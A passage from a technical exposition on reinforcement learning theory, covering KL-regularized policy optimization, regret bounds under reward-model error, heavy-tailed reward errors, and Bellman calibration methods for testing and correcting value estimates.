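π_ref(a | x) × e^(ηR(x, a)).

If the original model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, then with η = 2 the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

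The penalty reduces the loss from small reward errors. Any policy π falls short of π* by exactly the average of KL(π ‖ π*) divided by η. If π is optimal for an estimated reward that is within ζ of R everywhere, this shortfall is at most ηζ²/2. With η = 10 and ζ = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.05, while a greedy choice without the penalty could lose 2ζ = 0.2. The 2ζ bound also holds with the penalty, so the squared bound is tighter only when ηζ is below 4.

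Hong and colleagues study a learner that also has to explore. In the one-step problem, the class contains N reward functions, one of which is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. The learner knows ζ, adds it to an optimistic bonus, and samples from the policy that is optimal for the resulting reward estimate. The stated regret over T rounds is at most of order

η × [ D log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ],

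with probability at least 1 − δ, where D is a complexity measure similar to the eluder dimension.

The term Tζ² can't be correct for every class, because it has no factor for the class's complexity. In the earlier hidden-action problem, suppose one of A actions earns Δ more than the others, π_ref chooses uniformly, and η = 2 log(A)/Δ. A learner that hasn't found that action loses about Δ/2 per round. With a million features and Δ = 63ζ, the construction allows about 5 × 10¹³ actions, so the learner can lose about 31ζ per round for trillions of rounds, while ηζ² is only about ζ. The ratio of this loss to ηζ² grows without limit as the number of features increases. The error probably comes from the bonus, which includes ζ only once. Widening the confidence radius over time, as the earlier online algorithms do, would multiply Tζ² by D.

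For episodes of H steps, the Bellman operator replaces the largest next value with (1/η) log E[e^(ηf)], where the average is over actions from π_ref. The class must come within ζ of the backups of the functions that the algorithm actually uses. This is weaker than approximate completeness, but the designer can't check it in advance because those functions depend on the data. The main theorem assumes that the following conditions hold with high probability:

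- The estimates never fall below the optimal values, and they exceed the backups by at most twice the bonus.
- The squared bonuses add up to at most a constant times β²D + HTζ², where β is the confidence radius and D now adds up the complexities of all steps.
- Bonuses and regret along the sampled trajectories are close to their expected values.

Regret over T episodes is then at most of order ηH²β²D + ηH³Tζ², up to logarithmic factors. With η = 1, H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the last term is 0.1 per episode. A corollary for a specific algorithm keeps β² logarithmic. The corollary covers the one-step problem when H = 1, so the hidden-action example contradicts it too. If β² has to grow with Tζ², the first term in the theorem adds another ηH²D × Tζ² to the bound. When ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a range of guesses, as Li and Yang do.

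None of these results gives a reason to expect a small ζ. Because ζ is a pointwise bound, it covers every possible response, including nonsense that no person has rated. Reward models learn from ratings of a limited set of responses, and a low average error on those doesn't limit the error on the unusual responses that optimization finds.

Hong and colleagues point to recent studies in which the KL penalty fails to protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose that, for every M, the reward model's score is too high by more than M on one in M² responses from the original model. For M = 1,000, this is one response in a million. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time gains at least 10 in measured reward from the errors alone, yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08. As M increases, the false gain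 grows in proportion to M, while the divergence grows only like log M. The theorems exclude this case because they assume rewards and estimates between 0 and 1. Clipping a reward model's output to that range would limit the false gain, but it wouldn't make ζ small.

### Measuring the error from data

Without a theoretical bound on ε, a practitioner cannot directly measure the distance to Q*, and Steier notes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. For linear classes, Steier suggests a partial test in which the practitioner collects data with a random policy, fits value functions by regularized least squares, and checks whether the Bellman residuals on held-out data grow with the horizon. If they do, Steier recommends richer features.

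This test can raise false alarms if it squares individual residuals. Suppose the first step leads with equal probability to a state that earns 1 at each of the n remaining steps or to a state that earns nothing. The correct value of the starting state is n/2, but every observed residual there is n/2 or −n/2. The mean squared residual is therefore n²/4, which grows with the horizon even though the value function is exact.

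The test can also miss errors. Data from a random policy may contain few of the states that a good policy reaches, and small residuals with the same sign add up along a trajectory. Enlarging the class after a failed test may not help, since adding functions can increase the inherent Bellman error.

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker requirement that is easier to test. A value predictor v for a fixed policy is Bellman calibrated if

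v(S) = E[ R + γv(S′) | v(S) ],

where R is the reward and S′ the next state under that policy. Among all states with a predicted value of 5, for example, the average backup must also be 5. Checking this at every state separately would require a model of the whole state space, whereas checking it for each predicted value is a problem in one dimension.

The calibration error is the root mean square of the average residual at each predicted value. To estimate its square, van der Laan and Kallus multiply the residual of each transition by the average residual of other transitions with similar predictions. The noise is independent across transitions, so it averages out. Grouping states by prediction provides the second sample that Baird's method needed a simulator to obtain. If the data come from another policy, the estimate combines reweighted data with a model of the backup, and is unbiased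 if either the weights or the model is correct.

A calibrated predictor can still be inaccurate. Let V be the true value function of the policy. The error of v, as a root mean square over the data, satisfies

‖v − V‖ ≤ √C/(1−γ) × ( calibration error + refinement error ).

The refinement error is the distance from V to the best function of v alone, and C measures how far the policy can drift from the data when the learner distinguishes states only by their predictions. In the earlier customer example, LSTD valued every customer at 9.9. This is perfectly calibrated because the average backup is 0.99 + 0.9 × 9.9 = 9.9, so no calibration test on that log would have revealed the problem. The refinement error is only 0.1, the error of the best constant, but √C is 9.1, so the bound is about 9.05, and the actual error is 8.9.

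Van der Laan and Kallus also correct a trained predictor. They sort states into B bins by their original prediction, replace each prediction with the average backup in its bin, and repeat the averaging with the new predictions. After enough rounds on n transitions, the calibration error is at most of order √((B/n) log(n/B)), plus a smaller sampling term and any error from the weights and the model. This bound holds without assuming completeness or realizability. Averaging a backup within bins gives another function that is constant on each bin, so completeness holds automatically for the averaged backup. The bound on the value error still contains the distance from V to the nearest function that is constant on each bin, multiplied by a coverage factor and 1/(1−γ).

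In synthetic tests with a predictor whose training stopped too early, the correction reduced the mean squared value error by about 20%. On data from a simulated hopping robot, a variant that chooses its bins from the data reduced the estimated calibration error of a neural network's predictions by 23%. The network's mean squared Bellman error hardly changed, and its error in predicting the returns of eleven policies fell by only about 2%.

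Bellman calibration gives states with the same prediction the same new value. Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, describes a case where the true value is the sum of two independent parts and the predictor captures only the first. Grouping states by prediction then provides no information about the second part. In some of the paper's experiments, Bellman calibration made the original predictor worse. Morimura instead trains a model of the error on a small sample collected under the policy of interest, groups states by that model's output, and adds one correction per group. This improved the original predictor in every environment tested.

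Morimura's method also shows why one-step data measure value error only indirectly. Suppose a predictor is too low by 0.9 in one state and by 1 in the state that always follows it. With γ = 0.9, the average residual in the first state is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the test detects no error there. Complete episodes avoid this problem because the observed return minus the prediction equals the value error on average. But they measure the error for the policy that produced them, so measuring it for Q* in this way would require running an optimal policy.
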